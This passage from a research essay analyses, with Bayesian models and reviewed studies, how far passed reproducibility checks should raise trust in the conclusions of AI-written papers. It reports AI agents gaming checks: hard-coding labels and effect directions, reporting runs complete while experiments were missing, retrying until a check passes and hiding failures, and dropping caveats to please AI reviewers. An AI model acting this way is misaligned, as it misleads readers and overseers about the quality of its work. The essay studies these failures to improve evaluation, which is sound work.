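With the numbers above, the pair's probability rises by 0.6 × 0.145, or 0.087, from 0.513 to 0.600. The pair gains less than H does unless X was already certain. The probability of X, that the inference is sound, stays at 0.6. *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism* (Pitts, 2011) gives a plainer example, the hypothesis that all swans are white and all lions are brave. Seeing white swans makes this combined hypothesis more probable, but it doesn't make it any more probable that all lions are brave.

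Expressing a rise in probability as a ratio can hide this. The pair's probability rises by a factor of 1.17 (0.600 ÷ 0.513), and so does the number's (1 ÷ 0.855). Hawthorne and Fitelson show that the two factors are always equal when the tacked-on claim is irrelevant in their sense. Someone who thinks of the rise as "17% more likely than before" will therefore think the paper's conclusion has gained as much as its arithmetic.

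Evidence can even make one part of a claim less probable while making the whole claim more probable. The rerun might reproduce the 82.1% and also show that the network's weights had shrunk sharply. That would favour the rival explanation, so the probability that redundancy accounts for the gain would drop from 0.60 to 0.55. But the number would now be certain, so the probability that the number is right and redundancy accounts for the gain would rise from 0.51 to 0.55. Cases like this refute the special consequence condition when "confirms" means "makes more probable". *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* uses a counterexample that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave in 1950.

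The condition probably seems obvious because "confirmed" has another common meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) distinguishes confirmation as a rise in probability from confirmation as "firmness", meaning a high probability given all the evidence. The condition is true for firmness, because a pair of claims can never be more probable than either one alone. If a reader accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.6, the pair qualifies after the rerun, so the inference must qualify too. But the inference already had a probability of 0.6 before the rerun.

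### Support through the author

Hawthorne and Fitelson's formula applies only if, given that the number is right, a paper is no more likely to pass the check when its interpretation is sound than when it isn't. This condition would fail if the same habits produced both working code and sound reasoning. A pass would then be evidence that the author has those habits, and so would also support claims that the check didn't test.

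To see how strong this evidence can be, divide authors into careful and careless ones, in equal numbers. Careful authors draw sound conclusions with probability 0.8 and careless ones with probability 0.2. Their code passes the check with probability 0.9 and 0.3. Of 100 papers, 50 have careful authors, and 45 of those pass. The other 50 have careless authors, and 15 of those pass. So 45 of the 60 passing papers, or 75%, come from careful authors. Belief in the conclusion of a passing paper should be

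0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

up from 0.50. That is a substantial rise for a claim that nobody examined, and all of it is earned.

If everyone gets better at code, careful authors might pass with probability 0.95 and careless ones with probability 0.90. The difference in how well they reason is unchanged, but careful authors now make up only 51.4% of those who pass, and belief in the conclusion reaches only 0.51.

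The general formula takes a few lines. Write p for the share of careful authors, a and b for the pass rates of careful and careless authors, and s and t for the rates at which their conclusions are sound. The overall pass rate is pa + (1 − p)b. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a passing author is careful is pa divided by that rate. Subtracting p, the chance before the check, leaves

p(1 − p)(a − b) ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

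Belief in the conclusion before the check was ps + (1 − p)t, so each increase in the chance of a careful author raises it by s − t times as much. Therefore

rise = p(1 − p)(a − b)(s − t) ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

The formula gives 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 0.15 for the original figures and 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.6 ÷ 0.925, or about 0.008, for the improved coders. It assumes that among authors of the same kind, passing the check is unrelated to reasoning soundly. It leaves out the additional support a real paper might gain through the number.

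If a equals b, or s equals t, a pass adds nothing by this route. The factor p(1 − p), which is easier to overlook, is largest when careful and careless authors are equally common, and shrinks towards zero as the reader becomes sure which kind wrote the paper. With 95% careful authors and the original rates, a pass adds only 0.02. This matters for AI-written papers because one version of a research agent may produce thousands of them. A reader who knows the system's record already knows most of what a pass could reveal about the author. A pass can still be evidence of how carefully the agent worked on this particular paper, since its care can vary from one run to the next.

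A failed check should lower belief in the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if confirmation is defined as a rise in probability, a result can count in favour of a hypothesis only if its absence would count against it. With the original rates, a failure lowers belief from 0.50 to 0.275. With the improved coders, it lowers belief to 0.40, a fall about twelve times as large as the rise from a pass. When nearly all papers pass, a pass is almost worthless as a sign of good reasoning, but a failure should still make readers doubt the conclusion.

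### Passing after several attempts

So far each author has had one try. A research agent can run the check privately, change something and run it again, and show readers only the version that passed. If the attempts are independent, a careful author with five of them passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.1⁵, which is practically 1. For a careless author the probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. Readers who see only the final pass should then believe the conclusion with probability 0.53, not 0.65:

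| Attempts allowed | Careful authors who pass | Careless authors who pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 0.56 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 0.53 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 0.50 |

The philosophical literature on "use-novelty" has a similar idea. On that view, a fact that a scientist used to build a theory can't also confirm the theory, because the theory was bound to fit it. An agent that keeps going until its paper passes removes the risk of failing in much the same way.

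How much a passed check should change belief in a paper's conclusion depends heavily on the number of attempts. A reader who knows that the paper passed on the first try can raise that belief to 0.65. If the reader learns that it failed four times before passing, belief should drop to about 0.20, because a careful author is very unlikely to fail four times in a row. When the history is undisclosed, the reader can't tell which case applies.

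The table is based on independent attempts, which is a simplification. An agent that learns from each failure will pass sooner than the table suggests, so its eventual pass is even weaker evidence of care. Retrying won't much help an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake, so its passes keep more of their value as evidence.

If the agent finds a real bug and fixes it, the number is right however long that took, and the support that comes through the number is intact. But that support also weakens if wrong numbers can pass by luck. A check that passes 10% of wrong numbers on a single try will pass 41% of them within five independent tries. In the regulariser example, the chance that the number and the inference both hold then rises only to 0.56 rather than 0.59.

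### Testing a source on what is already known

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, use a model much like the one above, with a scientific instrument in place of the author. The instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth, and the scientist doesn't know which. In their worked example, the scientist starts with a probability of 0.5 that the hypothesis is true and 0.5 that the instrument is reliable. The instrument tests for a consequence that has a probability of 0.75 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false. A randomiser gives a positive report half the time. One positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.625.

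The scientist can do better by calibrating the instrument. Bovens and Hartmann imagine an archaeologist with a doubtful technique for dating artefacts, who first tests it on pieces with dates carved into them. If it gets two of these dates right, then with the same starting values the chance that it is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and belief in the hypothesis rises from 0.625 to 0.70.

Checking an AI-written paper's numbers and then trusting its explanation is a calibration of this kind. Calibration works for the archaeologist because the test pieces are "roughly of the same nature" as the piece in question, and the results for both depend on whether the technique works. An agent's reliability at computing may differ from its reliability at interpreting. If the two are unrelated, two correct calculations leave belief in the interpreted hypothesis at 0.625. If they match three-quarters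 of the time, it rises to about 0.66. How much correct calculations should raise belief in the interpretation therefore depends on how the two reliabilities are related, which recalculation cannot establish.

In the same model, a second favourable report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can lower belief. Suppose the instrument is equally likely to be reliable or to be a randomiser that gives favourable reports 90% of the time. Suppose also that each consequence has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. The first favourable report raises belief from 0.50 to 0.56, and the second lowers it to 0.53. Because both consequences were unlikely, two favourable reports suggest that the instrument gives favourable reports regardless of the truth, and the chance that it is reliable falls from 50% to about 5%. Readers have similar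 grounds for suspicion when an agent writes its own checks and all of them pass, as with the program that reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned experiments were missing.

Bovens and Hartmann warn that their independence assumptions need to be relaxed for an instrument that accurately measures the wrong thing. Some research agents are more like that instrument than like a randomiser. An agent that habitually mistakes correlation for causation will do so again on the next run, with the same confidence. Agreement among ten of its papers would be poor evidence, because all ten contain the same error.

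### Whether coding skill goes with interpretive care

Someone could object that credibility spillover needs no special name because it is just sensible inference about competence, which people make all the time when judging strangers' work. In the model, this objection holds when authors who pass more often are also markedly better at drawing conclusions, as the 0.15 rise in the first example shows. Among human researchers that seems likely to some degree, since documenting code and thinking of rival explanations both take patience.

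Even for papers written by people, though, someone has to measure how closely passing a check is connected to being right. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes the SCORE programme, a project with 865 researchers that examined social and behavioural research separately for reproducibility, replicability and robustness. Robustness here means that other justifiable analyses agree. Because the tests are separate, researchers can ask how well success on one predicts success on another. None of the three tests whether an explanation is right, so AI-written papers would need a fourth test for that.

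There are signs that AI agents can have one of these skills without the other, as in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of more than 25,000 runs in which about half of the reasoning traces analysed contained untested claims. Visible effort may be no better a guide to a paper's quality than working code, since Lee and colleagues found that longer runs did not necessarily produce better papers.

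*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) shows that a correct answer can reveal little about the work behind it. AI agents analysed a synthetic biobank, a simulated collection of health data whose true causes the designers know. Three attempts identified exactly the right set of causal drivers of a disease, but their reasoning differed widely. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B screened for correlations and then wrote the label "aligned" into their code instead of working out how each driver related to the outcome. GPT-OSS-20B also hard-coded the directions in which a treatment should act. A grader who looked only at the list of drivers could not have told these attempts from a proper causal analysis.

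In *Solver to System* (2026), models judged whether simulation code was physically valid, first by reading it and then with the option to run it. Running the code raised accuracy on average, with gains of 9.3 points for Gemini 2.5 without extended thinking and 1.9 points for Gemini 3.7, which was already at 93%. But some models that correctly called a program invalid gave the wrong reason. When the code contained misleading comments, Gemini 2.5 without thinking scored an invalid program above its valid counterpart about as often after running them (13%) as before (12%). With thinking, the rate fell from 15% to 6%. How much running code improves a model's judgment evidently varies between versions and settings within the same model family.

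These findings still don't show that a pass is uninformative, because an agent can be much worse at interpreting than at computing but do both well on the same papers. Suppose Kosmos's rates for single statements, 85.5% for data analysis and 57.9% for interpretation, were the rates at which some system's papers passed a check and reached sound conclusions. The share of passing papers with sound conclusions could then be anywhere from 51% to 68%, so a pass could raise belief in a conclusion by as much as ten percentage points or lower it by as much as seven.

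Lee and colleagues' totals for GPT-6-Astra leave the same uncertainty about a real system. Overall, 47% of its papers had adequate analysis. Among the papers that passed the integrity check, the share could be anywhere from 27% to 64%.

To measure how far a pass should raise belief in a given AI system's conclusions, evaluators would need to count papers in four groups: passed and sound, passed and unsound, failed and sound, failed and unsound. They would test one version of the system with fixed settings, and repeat the count for each new version. They would record how each paper did on its first attempt and keep the failures in the sample. Experts who didn't know the check results would then judge each conclusion. A pass justifies raising belief by the share of sound conclusions among passing papers minus the share among all papers, which can be computed without dividing authors into careful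 and careless. If the experts also judged whether each conclusion would follow if the numbers were right, the evaluators could separate what a pass shows about the author from what it shows about the number.

The number of papers needed depends heavily on how often papers fail the check. With the original pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3, about 50 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting the link between passing and soundness at the usual 5% threshold. With pass rates of 0.95 and 0.90, it would take about 2,300, because so few papers fail. At those rates, a pass should raise a reader's belief in the conclusion by less than one percentage point, so knowing whether the link exists would matter less to that reader.

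## How far passed checks do raise the trust of readers and reviewers

The most direct way to measure credibility spillover would be to give people the same paper with different reproduction results and ask how far they believe its explanation. No such experiment seems to exist, for AI-written papers or any others. The evidence is indirect and comes from conference reviewing, from experiments on badges, citations and warning labels, and from tests of AI reviewers. Little of it separates trust in a result from trust in the paper's interpretation of it.

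### Code at NeurIPS

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a policy that expected authors to release code only for accepted papers, by the deadline for the final version. It did not expect reviewers to use code in judging whether the work was sound. Even so, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) found that reviewers gave these papers higher scores (p < 10⁻⁸).

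A p-value that small nearly rules out chance, but it doesn't mean the difference was large. The conference had 6,743 submissions. If each counts as one observation, a gap of about a seventh of a standard deviation between papers with and without code would be enough to produce that p-value.

In a survey after the review period, reviewers said 5,298 times that code was provided, 2,255 times that they had looked at it, and 1,315 times that it had been useful. In the 57% of cases where they had not looked at the code, only its presence could have affected them.

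The code itself may not have raised the scores. A team that has presentable code months before anyone requires it has probably also finished its experiments early, or has more people, and its paper might have scored just as well if reviewers hadn't seen the code. Purely theoretical papers have no code to submit, and reviewers may score them differently for other reasons. A higher score could also be a deliberate reward for openness, which doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer found the paper's conclusions more believable. ICML, another large machine learning conference, told authors that year that code availability would count in its decisions.

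The conference's own records could help show whether the code itself raised scores. The association is between scores and what authors declared on a checklist, and for 28.5% of the papers declared to have code, no reviewer reported seeing any. If those papers scored as well as the other papers with code, the code was probably not the cause. If their advantage disappeared, reviewers were probably responding to the code. A conference could test this more directly by hiding the code from a random half of its reviewers.

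### What researchers say they look for

Researchers say that signs of checking matter to them. *Credibility of preprints* (Soderberg, Errington and Nosek, 2020) surveyed 3,759 researchers about preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The researchers rated how important 19 kinds of information were for judging a preprint's credibility. Majorities rated eight of them very or extremely important. Seven of these concerned openness, such as links to the data, or independent verification, such as whether the results could be reproduced computationally. The eighth was conflicts of interest. Most respondents gave little weight to anonymous comments and simple endorsements.

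People can be wrong about what sways them, so these ratings don't measure the actual effect on their trust. The survey in *Credibility of preprints* also covered the credibility of the preprint as a whole, without separating its numbers from its explanation. Someone who answered that a successful reproduction makes a preprint more credible may have been thinking of either or both, and that answer is sensible for the numbers but doubtful for the explanation.

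*How Do We Choose Our Giants?* asked people who had published psychology articles a narrower question. They rated how each of 76 attributes of a study, including preregistration, sample size and statistical methods, would change their confidence that the finding would replicate. But a finding can replicate every time and still be explained wrongly, as the speed-up from batch normalisation was.

In interviews for *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023), participants mostly estimated a paper's quality from the rigour of its methods and the availability of its materials. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2022) describes reproducibility as "a good proxy" for the past experience on which trust depends. Its argument is that readers can trust a study's conclusions more if a reanalysis reaches the same ones than if it reaches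 different ones. That comparison is right, but two analyses that share a false assumption about what the results show will also reach the same conclusion, and rerunning code guarantees that they share it.

### Badges and preregistered plans

Some journals print badges on articles whose authors have shared their data or materials, or registered their plans in advance. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) reports three experiments, with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Each participant saw two of three versions: badges awarded, badges visibly not awarded, or no badges at all. Badges affected trust in the scientists as expected in all three groups, except that awarded badges did not clearly raise the public's trust above the level with no badges.

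These experiments measured trust in the authors, so they test the route through the author described in the previous section. Some of the rise in trust may well be justified, since people who share their data may also be more careful. The experiments don't show whether participants also believed the authors' interpretation more.

Badges and similar signals have done less well in studies of trust in particular findings. SIPS's *Trust in (open) science* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference in Budapest, notes that members of the public have said they trust research more when it follows open-science practices, but that in experiments these practices did not change trust in specific studies. People may not know what the practices are for, so in a representative survey of 276 people in Austria, the speakers gave participants an introduction to open science before they read summaries of psychological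 findings. The practices still did not raise trust as predicted, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect, and the introduction was brief.

Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) tried the same kind of test on researchers in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*. Their e-mails reached 9,019 authors of psychology articles, and 654 completed the study. Each read about a fictional experiment in which a high dose of caffeine made people worse at mentally rotating objects. The description said that the experimenters had documented no plan in advance, had posted one publicly, or had submitted one that the journal reviewed and conditionally accepted before the study began (a registered report). Participants then rated their trust in the results from 1 to 9.

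Two-thirds of the participants gave unexpected answers when asked whether the description had mentioned a plan and whether they knew the researcher. Field and colleagues had committed to excluding these people, which left 209, only 24 of whom had read about a publicly posted plan. The result for the remaining 209 was inconclusive. In the full sample, average trust was about 4.9 with no plan, 5.3 with a posted plan and 5.2 with a registered report, but the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive there too.

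An earlier pilot had strongly supported an effect, but its materials were a few simple paragraphs and a graph, while the main study used a realistic summary with methods and statistics. A signal of quality may sway people when they have little other information and be overlooked among the details of a real paper. Field and colleagues also acknowledge that the check questions were confusingly worded, so many of the excluded researchers may have noticed the plan.

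### Citations that few people check

Citations are the check that ordinary users of AI see most often. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. Nearly half of those who saw citations were given random links, taken from the results for other people's questions.

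Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations added 0.39 points and that making them random reduced this gain by 0.27. Random citations therefore added about a third as much as relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their data support this less firmly than the effect of relevant citations. Judging by the group sizes, the standard error of that remaining 0.13 points is about 0.1, so the true effect of random citations could be zero. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which understates the uncertainty. Random citations clearly did not lower trust below the level with no citations, although a link to a page about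 something else ought to count against an answer.

One reason is that participants rarely checked the citations. They could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. When they checked a random citation, average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations.

Trust was generally lower when people checked. Doubt may have prompted the check, as Ding and colleagues interpret it, rather than the check lowering trust. Trust did not fall on later questions after someone had uncovered a random link, which suggests that glancing at one address did not change people's minds about the system.

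These were short answers to everyday questions, so the ratings don't measure trust in an argument. But with the random links, as with the genuine references behind claim drift, readers have to discover for themselves that the source doesn't support the claim.

### What people infer from a missing warning

Checkers often report only the problems they find. Experiments on news suggest how people interpret the lack of a warning on everything else. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 fabricated. One group saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the fabricated headlines. The other group saw no warnings.

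Warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the false headlines they were attached to, from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also raised the perceived accuracy of unmarked headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues call this increase the implied truth effect. It was small, about a third the size of the warnings' intended effect.

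In their second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was now the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines as well:

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
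| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people were more willing to share unstamped false headlines than they were with no fact-checking. Once "TRUE" stamps were added, people were slightly less willing to share those headlines than they were with no fact-checking.

Pennycook and colleagues show that a perfectly rational reader would behave in much this way. The argument is easiest to follow if fact-checkers never make mistakes (their own model allows for errors). Suppose a reader gives a headline a probability p of being true and thinks that fact-checkers have examined any given headline with probability c. A true headline never gets a warning. A false one escapes a warning only if nobody checked it, which has probability 1 − c. By Bayes' theorem,

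belief after seeing no warning = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Participants in the second study had read that fact-checkers examined 75% of the headlines. With c at 0.75 and p at 0.5, belief in an unstamped headline rises to 0.80. If the reader thinks that fact-checkers examine only a tenth of headlines, it rises to 0.53. If fact-checkers also stamp the headlines they confirm, the unstamped headlines are the ones nobody checked. True and false headlines are then equally likely to be unstamped, so belief stays at p.

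The participants' own accounts fit this explanation. Of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said they thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps.

The same formula offers one explanation for unearned spillover. FabScore examines only numerical results and figure labels, so c is zero for an explanation in an AI-written paper, and the lack of a warning should not change a reader's trust in it. A reader who doesn't know this might assume that a checker that can catch a hard-coded success rate also has an even chance of catching a bad explanation. That reader would apply the formula correctly but with c at 0.5 instead of zero, and so would raise their trust in the explanation from 0.5 to 0.67.

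The headlines were separate news stories, whereas the claims in a paper share an author. A warning about one claim is therefore also evidence of careless work, and should lower trust in the rest. This makes the implied truth effect a poor guide to papers in which a checker has found serious faults. It applies better to a paper with a clean report, or one whose few flagged numbers the agent has since corrected. The participants also judged the headlines without seeing the articles, and were recruited online without regard to expertise.

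Fact-checkers usually put warnings only on blatant falsehoods. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that misleading stories about real events, and conspiracy theories that draw a false conclusion from true events, would carry no warning and could gain credibility from the warnings on cruder fabrications. The study did not test this possibility, which comes closer to the case of research papers.

### How volume limits scrutiny

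Readers would rely less on such signals if they had time to examine the argument. NeurIPS submissions rose 39% in a year, from 4,856 in 2018 to 6,743 in 2019, and conferences have kept growing. In 2019 the organisers invited volunteers to try to reproduce the accepted papers. According to Pineau and colleagues, volunteers from 73 institutions claimed 173 of roughly 1,420 papers, and the organisers reviewed 84 of the resulting reports. Even this well-publicised effort at the field's main conference produced reviewed reports for only about 6% of accepted papers.

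Rerunning code is also easier than judging a paper's reasoning. Agents can now do much of the rerunning, so the number of component checks can grow with the number of papers. Expert judgement can't grow at that rate because it takes too much time; the team behind the shadow evaluations spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs for a handful of papers. As volume rises, more papers will reach readers with their numbers checked but not their reasoning.

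Conferences and individual reviewers have started using language models to help review papers. Cost is no obstacle. In one experiment, described below, 42,396 AI reviews and 4,080 rewritten versions of 120 papers cost $29,166, or less than 70 cents per review, even with the rewriting included. But AI reviewers can only make up for the shortage of expert attention if they judge the reasoning, and two recent experiments show that wording alone can change their verdicts.

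### AI reviewers and framing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two AI models rewrote each paper along six dimensions, once in each direction, with instructions to preserve the methods, the reported values and the findings. Five AI reviewers then scored the results. The table gives the average change from the original paper's overall score:

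| What the rewrite changed | Stronger or more elaborate version | Weaker or plainer version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the comparisons and patterns in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
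| Sophistication of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The reviewers' scores depended on how a paper presented the meaning of its results, how far it said they extended and how new it said they were, which are largely matters of interpretation. Elaborate vocabulary made no difference. If the rewriters followed their instructions, both versions of a paper would do equally well when someone reran the code or traced the numbers, but the reviewers still scored them differently.

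The average effects of rewriting were modest, though the best combination of rewriter and reviewer gained 0.93 points when the rewrite put more emphasis on the evidence. The same kind of rewrite could raise one reviewer's score and lower another's. Asking reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to framing. Low original scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall, which would happen in any second review if scores are partly random.

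The rewriting may have changed some of the content. The models could revise captions, tables and the presentation of results, and the automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations, labels and code. Some of the response to breadth may also be legitimate, because reviewers can reasonably care how broadly a paper's claims apply.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording more tightly, using 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a more confident style and a more hesitant one, without changing the evidence or the scope of the claims, and six AI reviewers scored both versions. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6%. With an acceptance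 threshold of 4.5 out of 10, its scores would have led to 21.0% of papers being accepted only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant version.

That 21.0% overstates how much confident writing usually matters, because Sonnet 4.6's average score was close to 4.5, where a small change is most likely to reverse a decision. GPT-5.5, which scored papers a point lower than Sonnet 4.6 on average, accepted only the confident version of 5.6% of papers and only the hesitant version of 1.0%. Two of the other models would have accepted almost every paper in either style.

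In tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores fit a penalty for hedging better than the reward for confident rhetoric that the team concluded was there. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, words like "may" and "appears", per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the hesitant ones 13.6, about nine times the original rate. All six reviewers scored the hesitant versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a follow-up test with three of the models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered all three models' scores, while removing emphatic words clearly affected the scores of only one.

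Penalising hedging is a problem for AI-written papers, since the agents in the shadow evaluations responded to criticism mostly by adding qualifications. Readers can fairly complain when they can't tell what a paper claims, but a careful caveat on an explanation is often the most accurate part of a paper. A research agent that revises its drafts to please a reviewer that penalises hedging has an incentive to remove such caveats.

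Sonnet 4.6 showed the strongest preference for confident papers, but its scores also agreed best with human reviewers' scores on the original papers, slightly better than the human reviewers' scores agreed with one another. A developer who tested only for agreement with people would have found it the best of the six models. This is credibility spillover from a check on the reviewer itself, since agreement on ordinary papers does not show that the model's scores depend on the evidence rather than the tone.

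It isn't clear that people would do better. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human raters score the same abstract lower when it reads like the work of a non-native speaker. When the researchers made similar changes to whole papers, none of the six AI reviewers showed a statistically significant preference.

### Whether experts already discount interpretation

Scientists know that authors oversell, and an experienced reader may skip the discussion and decide from the tables what the results mean. A successful rerun would then raise that reader's trust in the numbers but not in the paper's explanation of them.

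The two shadow evaluations are the best evidence for this view. Viet Nguyen did not dispute the TabPFN agent's measurements but still rejected its conclusion. Some participants in *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* were similarly wary of an AI system's estimates of whether papers would replicate. They wanted to know how it produced its scores, and one asked whether it would mark down recent papers for having few citations.

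But Nguyen had spent months on the same problem and knew that an AI had written the paper. Experts who started with less knowledge have accepted unsupported explanations from human authors, such as the original explanation of batch normalisation. The effect was easy to reproduce, which may have made the explanation more convincing, but we can't tell from this history whether it did. In the badge experiments, badges affected the social scientists' trust much as they affected the students', so professional training does not make people immune to such signals.

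Most papers that experts come across are also outside their own narrow specialty, and at first they see only a title, an abstract and perhaps a badge. Soderberg and colleagues asked about that stage, when researchers decide which papers deserve their time. Someone who would examine an argument closely in a formal review may still repeat its conclusion after reading only the abstract.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving all readers the same AI-written paper and telling only some of them that an independent rerun had reproduced its numbers. Each reader would then estimate how likely the main number is to be right, and how likely the explanation is to be right if the number is. Because the second estimate already assumes the number is right, confirming the number should not by itself raise it. If the second estimate were still higher among readers told about the rerun, they would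 be treating the rerun as evidence about the AI system that wrote the paper. The experimenters could then compare the difference with the system's actual record to see how much of it was justified.

If readers' estimates vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise. Such an experiment is easy to arrange with the public, but with researchers it would require e-mailing about 11,000 people, assuming they completed it at the same rate as in Field and colleagues' study.

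## Checks that test the inference as well as the numbers

Readers would have to guess less about a paper's explanation if someone had tested it. Such a test has to check the warrant, the assumption that links the result to the conclusion. Several developers have started with record-keeping, because a conclusion is easier to judge when its evidence is attached.

### Records that link claims to evidence

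*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research agent that keeps such records as it works. Its evidence graph, a database drawn from about 50,000 computer science papers, links each method to its components, known limitations, rival methods and test datasets. The graph also stores the passages behind these entries, so when XCIENTIST proposes a change to a method, a reader can look up the passage that prompted it. For the experiments, written contracts specify the baseline, the permitted changes and the files that each stage must produce, and a separate agent checks the output against the contract. The code must also allow each new component to be turned off, so that XCIENTIST can measure that component's contribution.

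Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other research agents for claim drift on three tasks: memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and solving heat equations with neural networks. They looked for mismatches between the cited source and the idea, between the idea and the code, and between the experiment and the conclusion. For each of these links they computed

claim drift rate = (confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims that need the link

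XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, lower than those of every other agent in all nine combinations of task and link. But the formula treats a claim with missing records like a claim that the records contradict. Adding up the published counts separates the two (a claim counts once for each link it needs):

| Agent | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after a wider search |
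|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 |

In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%, so nearly all of XCIENTIST's lead over EvoScientist came from more complete records. GPT-6-Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims. It found support for most of them, but it also found enough mismatches to bring the other agents' mismatch rates to between 8% and 19%, compared with 1% for XCIENTIST. The missing records had evidently hidden some real errors, but the number is less certain because human reviewers changed the automatic label to "supported" in six of 20 selected cases. The agents had also made different claims, so their rates are not directly comparable.

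Checking the link between experiment and conclusion does test the inference. In one case, XCIENTIST claimed that a technique for balancing parts of the loss made training more stable. Its records contained final errors and loss histories but no measure of stability. Both the automatic audit and the human reviewers marked the claim as a mismatch, although a search for the paper's numbers could have found all of them.

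In another mismatch, XCIENTIST called a component essential because performance collapsed without it. The test had skipped the component's training but left its random or frozen output in the final prediction. This showed that an untrained component lowers performance, but not that a trained one is needed.

The audit also recorded a mismatch where XCIENTIST wrote 1.75% for a figure that rounds to 1.76%. That error counts as much toward a drift rate as a wrong explanation does, so readers need the individual cases as well as the rate.

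Switching off a method's components one at a time shows which part produces a gain, provided that someone runs all the tests. On the memory task, XCIENTIST's design raised an answer-quality score from 0.306 to 0.391, but some of these tests were missing, so Wang and colleagues credited the gain only to the complete system. Even a full set of tests wouldn't show how a component produces the gain. For example, switching off the regulariser paper's penalty restores the plain network, and comparing the two can't show whether reduced redundancy or smaller weights caused the gain.

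Google Cloud's *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) requires a "chain of evidence" for every citation, number, method description and conclusion. A conclusion must follow from the other claims through reasoning that someone can verify. The audit reruns the scoring, looks for code that breaks the task's rules, confirms that references exist and compares the described method with the code. But it does not check conclusions, and the paper lists doing so among the problems still to solve.

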